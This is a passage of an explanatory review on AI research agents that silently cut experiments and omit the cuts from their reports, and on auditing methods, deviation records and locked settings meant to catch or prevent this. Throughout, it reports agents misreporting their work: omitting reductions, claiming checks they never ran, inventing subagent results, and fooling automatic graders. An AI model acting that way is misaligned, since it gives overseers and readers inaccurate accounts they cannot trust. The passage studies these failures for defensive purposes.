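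An agent that discovers a reduction late may not have time to repeat the experiment, but it can still change the report, which takes far less time than training for another 90 epochs. Fei and colleagues think agents fail to do this because nothing forces them to. The same model writes the review in the same run, and the harness accepts the report whether or not the agent has acted on the review.

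Agents do sometimes revise their claims. Kirgis and colleagues had their agents submit drafts repeatedly to several AI reviewers. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, without rethinking the research. This made the papers more honest but hard to read. One human grader described the writing as "dense and heavily hedged, often to the point of obscuring what was actually done". An agent that mentions a smaller batch size among dozens of minor caveats has disclosed the change, but many readers will miss it.

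In other cases the review contributes nothing. One GLM-5.2 agent never replaced the placeholder text "To be filled in Stage F" in the review fields of its results file. Stage F was the review. An agent running on MiniMax-M3 reviewed a statistical calculation that counted one factor twice, missed the mistake, and called the calculation the most publishable insight in the paper. Fei and colleagues found that agents missed fatal errors of this kind in about 63% of attempts. An attempt can count towards both figures because an agent may catch one serious flaw and miss another.

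An agent can also list many limitations without having reviewed its work thoroughly. Another GLM-5.2 agent ranked the barriers that keep small companies from adopting new technology. It calculated the ranking from weights it had chosen itself, so the barrier with the largest weight came out on top. The agent listed five limitations but not this one. Its robustness check only varied the same weights by up to 40%.

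### Training may reward reports that look complete

Training may also make omission more likely, although none of the explanations above requires the agent to gain anything from leaving out a change. Trehan and Chopra's coding agent described its work as "the first ever paper" in a field or claimed "seminal contributions", whatever it had found. They suspect that their agents' optimism comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more common. If people prefer agreeable and positive answers, the model may learn to present weak results favourably. Trehan and Chopra did not test this explanation and had no access to the models' training.

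The same could happen with automatic grading. Suppose a grader takes 10 points off a report that mentions a reduction, and 50 points off if it discovers a reduction the agent left out. If the grader discovers omissions with probability q, an agent that leaves out a reduction loses 50 × q points on average, which is less than 10 whenever q is below 20%. A grader that reads only the report will rarely discover that the agent trained for 10 epochs instead of 100, so q is close to zero. Training on such grades would reinforce leaving out reductions, even if no model reasoned about how to fool the grader.

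Some existing graders are easy to fool in this way. In AutoResearchEval, the agent that claimed to have read two historical texts in full also claimed to have catalogued 30 passages from one and 14 from the other as an extra check. Its code contained no such catalogue, but the automatic grader gave the work full marks in every category. Another agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5, found the method used in the study its task was based on and called it a replicable design, but then used a simpler measure of its own. It also got full marks, because its conclusion happened to point in the right direction.

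Sun and colleagues found that AI reviewers can also reward bad writing. In one development run, reviewers built on models from several companies gave high scores to a draft whose abstract looked absurd to human readers.

These scores show that a grader can miss an invented check or a replaced method, but not that developers train models on such scores or that models leave out reductions as a result. A better test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with a grader that reads only the report and one with a grader that also inspects the code and logs. If the incentive explanation is right, the first copy should leave more reductions out of its reports. No study found so far has made this comparison for research agents.

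The agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues became more cautious over time, giving up marketable claims in favour of negative results. Although this seems to contradict the explanation, their reviewers criticised unsupported claims, so caution may have been the best way to satisfy them. The agents were also not entirely even-handed. One reviewing tool was much more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this as important context in their final reports.

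### Omission or deception

An omission is deceptive if the agent knows that the change matters and leaves it out so that the reader will believe the planned experiment took place. If the agent has lost track of the change or thinks it unimportant, the omission is an oversight. The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| Test | The agent overlooked the change | The agent concealed the change |
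|---|---|---|
| Somebody asks about it afterwards | It admits the change if it can still find the record | It denies the change or plays it down, at least if admitting it has a cost |
| Somebody reads its reasoning from the writing stage | The change does not come up, or the agent calls it minor | The agent mentions the change and a reason to hide it |
| Disclosure costs the agent nothing | It still leaves the change out unless something draws its attention to it | It discloses the change |

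A habit of omitting changes, learned in training, would be hard to tell apart from an oversight. The agent might admit the change when asked and never reason about hiding it. It might also keep omitting such changes when disclosure is not penalized, because it learned the habit when disclosure was penalized. Evidence against deliberate deception therefore does not count against the incentive explanation.

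There is some evidence on the first test. The self-reviews in AutoResearchEval come close to asking the agent directly, and the agents often named serious flaws in their own work. OpenAI researchers Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied direct questions more systematically in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. They trained a version of GPT-5 to write a "confession" after its answer, an account of whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and it did not affect the reward for the answer. When the model had lied or left out shortcomings in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession. Training made the confessions modestly more honest.

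These results suggest that a model can often report a shortcut it has left out of its answer. They don't show whether the omission was deliberate, because a model that hid a shortcut to protect its score would also have a reason to admit it once the score was safe. An agent may also sincerely deny having reduced the batch size if context compaction has removed every trace of the change. Joglekar and colleagues tested several kinds of misbehaviour, including reward hacking and failures to follow instructions, but not research agents that had cut an experiment to fit a memory or time limit.

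For the second test, the best evidence comes from Kirgis and colleagues, who reviewed the raw model calls and all the code their agents had committed. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. Before the experiments, seven of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had expected the agent to search for a significant result or pick out favourable ones. The researchers did find five cases in which a subagent, a helper given work by the main agent, invented or misrepresented results. The main agent had instructions to double-check such work and caught all five before the final draft.

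This is reassuring, but the evidence comes from very few runs, all with plenty of resources. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit for model calls unspent, so the study provides little information about what an agent would write after a memory error or with ten minutes left.

The logs from AutoResearchEval include a more ambiguous case. An agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro tested methods for detecting slip on data it had generated itself, and concluded that none of them exceeded 85% accuracy. In its log, it called it "plausible" that its data might be harder than real data, then dismissed the possibility with arguments that did not address it, although an earlier version of the data had produced 100% accuracy. Fei and colleagues classify this as confirmation bias. The agent had clearly identified the objection, but nothing they quote shows an intent to mislead. Their definition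 of omitted limitations covers both deliberate and careless omissions, so the 62.2% rate in the previous section does not distinguish between them.

The third test has hardly been tried. The confession experiments come closest, because an admission could not lower the reward for the answer, but they did not involve research reports. The prompt in AutoResearchEval explicitly asked for disclosure, which makes disclosing easier, but the agents may have expected a cleaner report to score better.

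So far, the published cases fit oversight or habit better than deliberate concealment, because agents often describe a simplification openly in a code comment, a session log or a self-review. But an agent trying to hide a simplification would have little reason to remove these descriptions if it expected its reader to see only the report.

Researchers could test which explanation is right by using finished runs with a known unreported reduction. For each run, they would have three fresh copies of the same model write new reports. The first copy would get the files that the original writer used, the second the complete run record, and the third the complete record plus a credible assurance that disclosing changes will not lower its grade. If the second copy reports the smaller batch size and the first does not, the original writer probably lacked the information. If only the third reports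 it, the omission more likely came from an expectation that disclosure would lower the grade.

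## Finding a reduction after the run

To find the reductions in the constructed example, an auditor first has to know which files to open. The logs in AutoResearchEval, the benchmark of Fei and colleagues, can exceed four million characters, and an agent may leave several versions of its code. Starting from the report and looking up one setting at a time is therefore easier than reading everything.

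### Comparing the report with the run

An auditor can proceed as follows:

1. List every setting and every component of the method in the report, including baselines, seeds and test data.
2. Find each of them in the plan, the configuration, the code that ran and the log.
3. Mark every mismatch, then set aside equivalent repairs.
4. Search the code and the log for anything that affects the result but is missing from the report.

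Suppose the agent in the constructed example changed the batch size in the configuration file, set the epochs and seeds in the command that started the run, and tested the classifier with a "quick" option. The auditor's table would look like this:

| Setting | Report and plan | Configuration | Command and code | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | 50,000 | No change | 1,563 steps per epoch |
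| Batch size | 256 | 32 | No change | 1,563 steps per epoch |
| Epochs | 100 | 100 | 10 | Ends after epoch 10 |
| Seeds | 5 | 5 | 1 | Results for one seed |
| Test images | 10,000 | 10,000 | "Quick" option uses 500 | 16 test batches |

An auditor who compared the report only with the configuration file would find the smaller batch and miss the other three reductions.

The batch size isn't recorded in this log, but the auditor can work it out. At 32 images per step, 1,563 steps cover the 50,000 training images once, while at 256 they would process about 400,000 images. The 16 test batches of 32 contain at most 512 images.

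Many programs print their settings when they start, so "epochs: 100" at the top of a log may be just a copy of the configuration file. A line written at the end of each epoch is much stronger evidence of how many epochs ran, because it appears only if the program gets that far.

Working backwards from the code to the report catches changes to parts of the method that the report never mentions. *Dude* (2026), a system of language-model agents that looks for discrepancies between papers and code, works in both directions. One agent searches the code for notable choices not covered by the claims already taken from the paper, and another compares these choices with the paper. The system also filters out trivial choices, since any program contains many details that nobody would expect in a paper.

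### Why reading the code is not enough

A particular run uses only some of a program's code. Four common features of research code can mislead an auditor who reads the code without checking what ran.

If a training function defaults to 10 epochs and the agent's script doesn't pass it the 100 set in the configuration file, the program trains for 10. The auditor therefore has to check that the program actually uses the values in the file.

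An argument value set in the command that starts the program overrides the one in the file. The trajectory may be the only record of that command.

Fallback branches run when something goes wrong. For example, a program might respond to an out-of-memory error by halving the batch size and trying again. Its code would contain the planned batch size of 256 and the halving rule, but only a log could show that the program applied the rule three times and trained with 32.

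The "fast" option in Trehan and Chopra's card-game project was a test mode, a small version of an experiment that programmers use to check for errors. The quantum error correction program with the stored answer is a similar case. Fei and colleagues point out that it would pass every check except tracing which branch ran, because its code contained a real search.

The code may also have changed since the run. An agent could restore the batch size to 256 after its last experiment, perhaps to tidy up, and the final code would then match the report. Fei and colleagues tell their auditing agent to judge the final version, so that it doesn't blame an agent for code the agent has thrown away. That makes sense for most flaws, but to find an unreported reduction, the auditor needs the version that produced the reported number. File dates or a version history may identify that version.

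### Was the run long enough?

Some reductions are so large that simple arithmetic exposes them. In the constructed example, the planned 98,000 steps need about 13.6 hours at half a second each, but the agent's training run took about 52 minutes, which is enough for roughly 6,250 steps. To finish all 98,000 in that time, the processor would have had to run about 16 times as fast as expected. The auditor can conclude that the report is almost certainly wrong without knowing which setting the agent changed.

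The same check works on a correction. Suppose the agent, when asked, admits that it trained only one seed for 10 epochs with a batch size of 32, but the log covers only 21 minutes. At 0.2 seconds per step, the program could have completed 6,300 steps in that time, or about four epochs. The log is therefore too short for the corrected account as well as the original report, which would have required 39 times as long as the log covers.

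The check depends on a realistic time per step. In one attempt that Fei and colleagues describe, an agent timed a training step at 14.67 seconds. It recognised that the graphics processor was still warming up, measured again and got 0.10 seconds. It then switched from artificial to real data and got 0.22 seconds. An auditor who relied on the first measurement would expect training to take almost 70 times as long as it does, and might accuse an honest agent of skipping nearly all of the training.

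The auditor also needs to know how many processors the agent used, because the planned experiment would take only 2.7 hours with one processor for each seed. The auditor can rule out the planned experiment if the log covers too little time, but a longer log doesn't confirm that the agent ran it, because the program may have spent most of the time waiting or hanging.

A reader can sometimes detect a smaller test set from the reported accuracies alone, without any of the agent's files. If a classifier is tested once on 500 images, its accuracy must be a multiple of 0.2 percentage points, such as 80.20% or 80.40%. With 10,000 images, it could also be 80.27%. Suppose all six accuracies in a table, given to two decimal places, are multiples of 0.2. With 10,000 test images, each would have about a 1 in 20 chance of being such a multiple, so the chance for all six is about 1 in 64 million. The check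 is much weaker if the report rounds to one decimal place, because half of all rounded values are then multiples of 0.2.

### How much the files help

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah made an early case for auditing logs and code. They examined two open-source research systems for problems such as data leakage and selecting favourable results after the fact. These problems were far easier to detect with the logs and code than with the paper alone. They recommended that journals and conferences require these files for AI-generated research.

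Fei and colleagues compared two ways of auditing on 50 attempts that three human experts had labelled. Their auditing agent had the log, the agent's code and data, and the final report, and it could run code. The alternative was a single call to a language model, which received only the transcript of the attempt. Both used Claude Opus 5. For each of the 45 failure patterns, the researchers checked whether the model agreed with the experts:

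| | Auditing agent with files | Single call with transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.1% | 84.6% |
| Precision | 85.4% | 70.2% |
| Recall | 80.7% | 63.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.75 | 0.53 |

Recall is the share of the experts' findings that the model also found. The auditing agent missed about one in five of these findings, and the single call missed more than one in three. Precision is the share of the model's findings that the experts also found.

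Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose experts find a reduction in 20 of 100 reports, and a judge always answers "no reduction". The judge agrees with the experts on 80 reports, but its kappa is 0 because kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, which here is also 80%. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. The experts reached 0.85 among themselves, after five rounds in which they also refined the definitions of the patterns, so the auditing agent's 0.75 is fairly close to human agreement.

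Fei and colleagues attribute the improvement to the files, but the two judges also worked differently. The auditing agent had up to 90 turns and at least 90 minutes, followed detailed instructions, and had to meet the quotas described earlier. The single call had one chance to answer. Some of the 17-percentage-point gain in recall may come from the extra time and instructions. To isolate the effect of the files, the researchers would have to run the same agent with and without the files, keeping the instructions and time the same.

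The comparison also doesn't show how well someone would do with only the finished report. A transcript contains the agent's commands and much of their output, so even the single call had far more information than a reader of the report would.

The overall figures may not apply to unreported reductions, because Fei and colleagues do not give results for each pattern. They expect the agent to be more reliable on patterns that leave evidence in files, which would include code that differs from the claimed method.

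If the accuracy, precision and recall cover all patterns and attempts together, the experts found about 11 patterns per attempt in this sample and the auditing agent found about 10. Across all 800 attempts, however, the agent found about 16 per attempt. The sample may be unusual, or the agent may have been stricter in the full audit, in which case more of its findings there could be false alarms than the precision of 85.4% suggests.

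### Finding mismatches between papers and code

*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested how well 22 language models find discrepancies between research papers and their code. The test set contains 92 real discrepancies, taken from GitHub complaints and published attempts to reproduce papers, and 543 artificial ones. Each model received a paper and its code in a single prompt, without logs.

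The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real discrepancies. Newer models may do better. In 20 papers that the researchers examined more closely, 88% of the discrepancies GPT-5 reported and 95% of those Gemini 2.5 Pro reported were real, but the two models found only 51% and 41% of the known ones. A warning from such a model is therefore worth checking, but the absence of a warning is only weak evidence that a paper has no discrepancies.

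The models were best at finding steps that a paper describes but the code lacks, so they should help catch dropped components, such as the tree search in Trehan and Chopra's project. They were worst at finding important parts of the code that the paper doesn't mention, such as a hidden fallback. Baumgärtner and Gurevych suggest that this is because a model can use the paper as a checklist for the code, but has no such list when it must decide which of the code's many details belong in the paper.

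Their definition excludes most of the reductions in the constructed example. A different default setting does not count as a discrepancy if users can select the paper's value through a configuration file or a command. So code with a default batch size of 32 is consistent with a paper that reports 256, as long as users can set it to 256. This rule is reasonable for checking whether the code can reproduce the paper. But to find an unreported reduction, the auditor needs the log to see which value the agent actually used.

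### When the auditor misses it

An auditor with access to every file can still miss a reduction by checking the wrong thing. This happened in a case study in the paper on AGON by Sun and colleagues. The case study is weak evidence because, according to a notice in the paper, AGON generated it.

The project trained a router, a small program that chooses which of several robot-control models to use for a task. The researchers wanted to know whether combining weaker models could beat the best single model, so the router was not supposed to use the best one. But the coder agent's program contained a fallback that switched to the strongest available model whenever the router had low confidence. For weeks, the scientist agent interpreted the inflated success rates as progress.

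A human became suspicious because the numbers were too good, and found the fallback in the code. The coder agent then removed one code path to the best model but left another in place, so the human had to read the code again to eliminate the rest. About ten rounds of experiments had to be discarded. An auditor could have tested for this with less effort by deleting the best model's files and rerunning the program. If the program crashed or behaved differently, part of it was still using that model.

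This fallback is not known to have saved memory or time, so it may not count as a reduction. It still shows how a substituted method can stay hidden, because the program ran without errors and produced real success rates for the wrong system.

AGON's auditor agent made a simpler mistake in the same project. The humans had required six measurements to reach statistical significance before anyone wrote a paper. The auditor agent confirmed that the result directories existed and contained the right number of files, then concluded that no more experiments were needed. It had not opened the more than 30 files that were supposed to contain the winning design's measurements, and those files held only placeholder values. Other agents then drafted a paper about the nonexistent results.

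According to the case study, the humans later gave the same files to a single language model and asked it only to decide the next step. The model opened the files and found the problem immediately. This suggests that the auditor agent had enough information but failed because it did not look at the contents. A better check is to trace each number in the report to a result file.

The case study is inconsistent about how strict the auditor was. According to one passage, all 105 audits found problems that had to be dealt with before work could continue. According to another, this audit cleared the data and called for no more experiments. The paper's main text, which the notice does not cover, briefly mentions a paper drafted around invalid result files, so the basic event probably happened, but the details are less certain.

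A status message, like a file count, can mislead an auditor. The agent that carefully timed its training steps started the training in the background and ended its turn, expecting the harness to wake it later. The session closed first, the training stopped, and the training log was empty. The system still recorded the attempt as a "success" because this status meant only that the main process had ended normally.

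Fei and colleagues' auditing agent sometimes spent its whole time limit re-running calculations and could not finish its report. In such cases, the researchers allowed it up to three and a half hours so that it did not have to skip the checks. An auditor without that extra time might make an unreported reduction of its own by checking only some of the results and approving all of them.

### The audit of a published paper

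Trehan and Chopra's one finished paper, from the AS-1 project, went through peer review and a code audit. It tested a way to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules. The method used semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. Trehan and Chopra submitted it to Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

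Two AI reviewers and a human expert gave the paper a 4, a borderline accept. A third AI reviewer gave it a 6, a strong accept, and found no significant weaknesses. One of the AI reviewers who gave it a 4 objected that the paper's version of semantic entropy differed from the standard one. The reviewer could object to this change because the paper described it.

The conference organisers also audited the code, and the paper passed. The scope of this audit is unclear, and the meaning of a pass depends on it:

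| What the auditors did | What a pass could establish | What it could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code | The code contains the method in the paper | Which settings and branches the original run used |
| Ran a short test | The program works | That the original run was as large as reported |
| Compared the paper with the code and logs | The reported settings match the original run | Whether the plan was larger, unless they also had the plan |
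| Repeated the full experiment | The reported settings give similar results | That the original run used those settings |

In all four cases, a pass would be evidence about this paper only. It would also provide little evidence of how agents behave when training exceeds a memory or time limit, because this project avoided heavy computation. Trehan and Chopra have released the code and agent logs with the paper, so other researchers can compare them.

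## Making agents record and disclose reductions

The simplest measure is to tell the agent to report its changes. The prompt in AutoResearchEval did this, and agents still left critical limitations out of 62% of their reports. Nobody ran the benchmark without that instruction, so it may have reduced the omissions. Several research systems already include stronger measures, which restrict what an agent can change during a run or have software keep the records.

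### Estimating memory and time before the run

In the constructed example, the agent could have learned most of what it needed from a few minutes of trial training. The trial fails with an out-of-memory error at the planned batch size of 256. It works with gradient accumulation over eight batches of 32, and each update takes about 1.6 seconds. At that rate, the planned 98,000 updates would take almost 44 hours, or 8.7 hours per seed. If the session lasts 24 hours, the agent knows before the real run that an equivalent procedure fixes the memory problem, but that one processor cannot finish all five seeds in time.

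The person who set the task can now decide what to give up before anyone has seen a result. They could also settle this in advance, with rules such as these:

1. Try equivalent repairs first.
2. If five seeds do not fit, use fewer, but at least two.
3. Ask before changing the number of epochs or training images.
4. Do not change the test set or the method.

Under these rules, the agent would train two seeds for the full 100 epochs in about 17 hours. It instead trained one seed for 10 epochs, which took 52 minutes. The best order of reductions depends on the research question. A study of a very small difference between methods may need all five seeds more than it needs the last 20 epochs. The auditing system of Yu and colleagues already applies rules of this kind to memory errors.

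An agent that chooses its own question can take the limits into account even earlier. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, had an agent choose a question, run the study on a laptop and write the paper. It had 12 hours for the first draft, and no experiment could take more than 30 minutes. Before choosing, the agent ran short feasibility tests for its three best candidates, and it had to narrow any question it rated as hardly feasible. Narrowing at this stage is not an unreported reduction, because the plan already describes the smaller study. All five runs produced a draft in time, two of them with less than 20 minutes to spare. However, agents may settle for modest questions. An AI reviewer gave all five drafts 2 out of 5 for generality, although the time limits may not be the reason.

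### Checking the code before the run

A trial run shows that a program is slow but may not show why. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems at Amazon in which agents spent twelve weeks improving models for book recommendations. In the system that needed more computing, one experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several graphics processors. A separate agent, the Code Fixer, therefore reviewed and rewrote each program before it ran. The first time the researchers used it, it corrected 14 bugs. Four would have caused out-of-memory errors, and another would have made a job meant for eight processors run on only one for more than ten hours.

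The cheaper system had no such check, and 11 experiments in a row failed for the same reason before a human stepped in. The agent had made a batch ten times larger, and the evaluation could not process it within its 600-second limit. Chandran and colleagues still think that checks before execution are worthwhile only for expensive experiments. For cheap ones, they prefer to restore the previous settings automatically after a failure, as happened after out-of-memory errors in 4 of 21 experiments in one run. This works well in a search for good settings, because the agent can try others. It doesn't help when a planned experiment requires the settings that failed.

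The Code Fixer is supposed to prevent unreported reductions, but it could also cause them. It rewrites the program directly, without describing the bugs to the agent that designed the experiment. If it lowered the batch size to avoid an out-of-memory error, that agent might never detect the change. Chandran and colleagues do not report such a case, but a deviation record should cover the fixer's edits too.

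### Locking the settings

Agents do not reliably follow written rules about settings. In the cheaper Amazon system, a file that carried findings between runs contained a warning that training for 100 epochs causes overfitting and an instruction not to test it again. The agent tested it at least six times, usually arguing that circumstances had changed. According to Chandran and colleagues, this kind of durable memory made repeated mistakes rarer but did not stop them.

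A stricter approach is to lock parts of the software so that the agent cannot change them. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, built a system in which a language model tunes the training of spacecraft controllers. The model can change only the values in a marked part of the training program. The system refuses any change to the simulated physics, the source of the training data or the evaluation on 128 test cases. It also rejects settings that the model has already tried, which prevents the model from repeating a failed experiment.

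The model must submit each proposal in a fixed form that states its hypothesis, the exact changes, why they should help, how they compare with the best result so far, and a numerical prediction of what would count as failure. The system logs every proposal, including rejected ones and failed runs. A system with a similar form could block a smaller batch size until the agent gives a reason and a likely effect.

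This lock would prevent only one of the four cuts in the constructed example, the smaller test set. The model could still change the number of epochs, the batch size and the amount of training data, because its task is to tune them. In a comparison of methods, these should usually be locked too, and the study's own results support this. In one of its two tasks, docking without entering a forbidden zone, only the amount of training data and the length of training clearly mattered on their own. Resetting the amount of data to its default raised the error score from 0.38 to about 6.6.

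The model also can't change the number of seeds. The system retrains the best candidates with new seeds, and it used ten for the published results. In the docking task, where lower scores are better, the settings with the best single result (0.33) averaged 0.61 over ten seeds, so they were replaced by settings that averaged 0.38. An agent that had used one seed to save time would have reported the less reliable settings.

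The lock works because the model can only propose an experiment or stop. Most coding agents can also run commands and edit files, so they can bypass the lock by passing a different value in a command or writing a new script. For such agents, the harness would have to keep the planned values where the agent cannot edit them and compare them with the values each run used.

### The deviation record

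If a planned setting does change, the agent should add an entry to a deviation record straight away, while it still knows the reason. For the constructed example, the record could look like this:

| Change | Reason | Alternative not used | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size 256 → 32 | Out-of-memory error | Gradient accumulation | Noisier gradients; learning rate may be too high |
| Epochs 100 → 10 | Full plan needs almost 44 hours; session lasts 24 | Two full seeds in 17 hours | Training unfinished; ranking of methods may reverse |
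| Seeds 5 → 1 | Same | Same | No estimate of the variation between seeds |
| Test images 10,000 → 500 | Evaluation timed out | Finding the cause of the timeout | At 80% accuracy, margin of error grows from 0.8 to 3.5 points |

The third column is meant to make the agent reconsider its cuts. Here it shows that none of the four was necessary in this form, and the last seems to rest on a wrong diagnosis. The full test set makes 313 batches of 32, which would take about a minute at training speed, and testing is normally faster than training. The timeout therefore probably came from a bug or slow image loading, and the smaller test set only hid the problem.

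Each entry should also record the time, the name of the log file, who approved the change, and whether the baseline was reduced in the same way. The agent can then write an accurate paragraph for the report: "We planned to run five seeds for 100 epochs each at batch size 256. We ran one seed for 10 epochs at batch size 32 and tested the model on 500 of the 10,000 test images. This run does not test the planned comparison."

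Fujimura's paper contains a real entry of this kind about its own study. The registered plan was to count five new runs and leave out an earlier pilot run. After three of the new runs had finished, Fujimura decided to count the pilot and make only four new runs. The paper reports the change as a deviation made after those three results were known, so readers can decide how much it matters.

Requiring a human to approve every change would be safer but slow, especially overnight. The agents in Fujimura's system could ask a human for permission, but they never did in five runs. They may not have needed it, or they may not have recognised when to ask. A list of settings that always require approval would leave less to their judgment.

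### Who keeps the record

An agent's record of its own work can contain mistakes. Fujimura's agents kept append-only records, in which they could add entries but were not supposed to alter old ones. In three of the five runs, context compaction led the agent to mistake an old message for a new one, and it extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. The extra time was harmless, but the error affected information that a reader needs to judge a time limit. In one run the agent noticed the extra entry and withdrew it. Fujimura took all the times in the paper from the records of a separate agent, which started and resumed the sessions.

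It is therefore better for software to record everything it can observe. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) gave their agents a program that logs each run's command, start and end times, error messages and output files. It also stores a hash of each file, a short code calculated from the contents, so that later edits are easy to detect. Runs that failed or that the agent later replaced stay in the log. The agent has to start its experiments through this program, but it has a reason to, because results from unlogged runs don't count.

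Such a log would contain the batch size of 32 if it appeared in the command or the settings file, but not the reason for it. To capture reasons as well, *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the usual paper with an "agent-native research artifact", a set of files containing the scientific argument, the code and its settings, a history of decisions and dead ends, and the raw results behind each claim. At the end of each working session, a tool goes through the conversation between researcher and agent, adds decisions and failed experiments to the history, and labels each entry as coming from the human or the AI. Nobody has to write extra documentation, but the tool consists of instructions for a coding agent, so a language model still decides what to record and may overlook a one-line change to the batch size. Some reasons exist only in the agent's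 own account, and confession training, described earlier, might help with those.

### Writing the report from the run record

In the constructed example, the false methods section came from the plan. The harness could prevent this by filling in a table of settings from the log, with the planned values next to the actual ones, and not letting the writing agent edit it. Human authors could use such a table too. Liu and colleagues checked 23 machine learning papers for 8,921 details needed to reproduce them and found only 45% fully specified. Hyperparameters were a common gap.

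Fujimura's system automates part of this step. A single command recalculates the numbers, tables and figures in the paper without a language model. A reviewer agent, built on a model from a different company than the research agent's, used this command to reproduce the reported numbers in all five first drafts.

The drafts could still mislead. One abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. Another presented an improvement from satellite data, although planned control runs with scrambled data had produced changes just as large. The reviewer could find both problems because the agents had to file their plans before the experiments. The agents then added the missing conditions and corrected the claims. However, the reviewer had only rerun the agents' own code and did not check the final versions. Two other AI models reviewed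 the final versions, but they saw only the papers, not the code or the records.

### Blocking claims without evidence

A stricter system accepts a report only when every claim has evidence from a run. Hans and Bilionis built such a system for agents that reproduce published papers without access to the original code. The agent lists the claims it must reproduce, called targets. A target counts as matched only if the agent has linked it to a successful run, the code and settings of that run, a comparison with the paper, and a place in the final report. The attempt is complete only when all targets are matched and the report exists.

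They tested the system in 12 attempts, three for each of four papers. The agents listed 158 targets, and the gate accepted all of them. How much this perfect score means depends on who set the standard:

| Decision | Made by |
|---|---|
| Which claims become targets | The agent |
| How close a result must be to count as a match | The agent, before it judges the result |
| Whether the required records exist and agree | A checking program |
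| Whether 39 numerical results meet fixed thresholds | The researchers, in a separate analysis |

The researchers separately checked the 39 results against thresholds based on the accuracy reported in the original papers, and 37 met them. One of the other two had an error of 4.8% against a threshold of 1%, and the other had an error of 16.4% against a threshold of 10%. The gate had accepted both because they satisfied the agent's own rules.

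The agents' standards also varied. For one paper, two attempts listed 8 targets and the third listed 25, mainly because it counted the panels of a figure separately. For another, the three attempts chose the same type of rule for only 5 of 11 claims. An agent could therefore pass the gate by leaving out a difficult claim or choosing a lenient rule. The instructions require the target list to be compared with the paper at the end, but the agent does this itself. It would be safer for the person who sets the task to write the targets and thresholds, as the researchers did for the 39 results.

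The gate has a useful rule for memory and time limits. If the agent lacks the computing power for a target, the target stays unmatched and the agent must record why. A result from a substitute method can appear in the report only as a deviation or a comparison. These attempts are weak evidence of how well the rule works, because no target stayed unmatched. The agents could use a cluster whose larger machines had eight H100 processors each.

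ScientistOne, another recent system, also links its claims to evidence. Chandran and colleagues point out that its evaluation used benchmark tasks with experiments that need little compute, where memory and time limits are probably less of a problem.

### A checklist for reports

Journals and conferences can ask for evidence even if they have no control over the agent. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* proposes a checklist for papers about such systems and counts how many of 24 systems already meet five of its items:

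| Item | Minimum evidence | Systems that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | List of the points where humans step in | 88% |
| Code | Repository that others can run | 83% |
| Attempts and selection | Number of attempts and the rule for choosing results | 67% |
| Seeds or execution traces | Files that allow a rerun | 38% |
| Check for novelty | Method and a checked sample | 38% |

The seeds and traces matter most here, because a trace would usually contain the change from 256 to 32. The rule for choosing results would help a reader notice that an agent ran five seeds and reported one. The survey also proposes, but did not count, reporting where each baseline came from and how much tuning it got. That would show whether a baseline was reduced more than the new method.

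None of the five counted items covers whether the run matched the plan. An agent could release its code, seed and full trace and still describe 100 epochs in the paper after running fewer. A record of deviations from the plan would be a sensible addition. The percentages are also approximate. A second person recoded ten of the systems from their abstracts alone and agreed with the first on 90% of the released files but only 60% of the selection rules.

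### Which measures have been tested

Of the systems described here, only the agent-native artifacts have been compared directly with the usual alternative. Liu and colleagues gave agents either an artifact or the ordinary paper with its code. Agents with the artifact answered 93.7% of questions about the research correctly, compared with 72.4% for those with the paper and code. Their success rate at reproducing results was 64.4%, compared with 57.4%. More complete records evidently help later agents, but the comparison doesn't show whether an agent that keeps such records is more open about its own reductions.

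The evidence for the Code Fixer comes from comparing successive phases of one project. The share of customers' next purchases that appeared among the top six recommendations was at most 4.17% before the researchers added the Code Fixer and reached 5.48% afterwards. By then the agents had also run more experiments, and Chandran and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the gain. Jain and Linares compared their language model with a random search over the same settings. The model did much better, but this comparison tests the model's choices, not the lock or the proposal form. Neither Fujimura nor Hans and Bilionis had a comparison group.

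The agreed order of cuts, the deviation record with alternatives, and the protected table of settings are proposals. Researchers could test them with agents that all face the same tight time limit. One group would get only an instruction to disclose changes, another would also have to keep a deviation record, and a third would have its settings table filled in automatically. Researchers would then compare the share of reductions missing from each group's final reports.

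### Costs and limits

The checks take time. In Fujimura's runs, the review took 20 to 73 minutes and the agent's response another 42 to 75, after 6.5 to 11.7 hours of work on the draft. The response had its own two-hour allowance. If records and reviews had to fit within the same time limit as the experiments, the measures against unreported reductions could cause more reductions. Retraining with ten fresh seeds takes even longer, since it adds ten training runs for each candidate.

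Old records can also mislead agents. Liu and colleagues found that a history of failed attempts helped agents extend earlier work faster, but could keep a capable agent from trying something new. A batch of 256 that does not fit in one processor's memory may fit in another's, so an entry recording that failure should specify the hardware.

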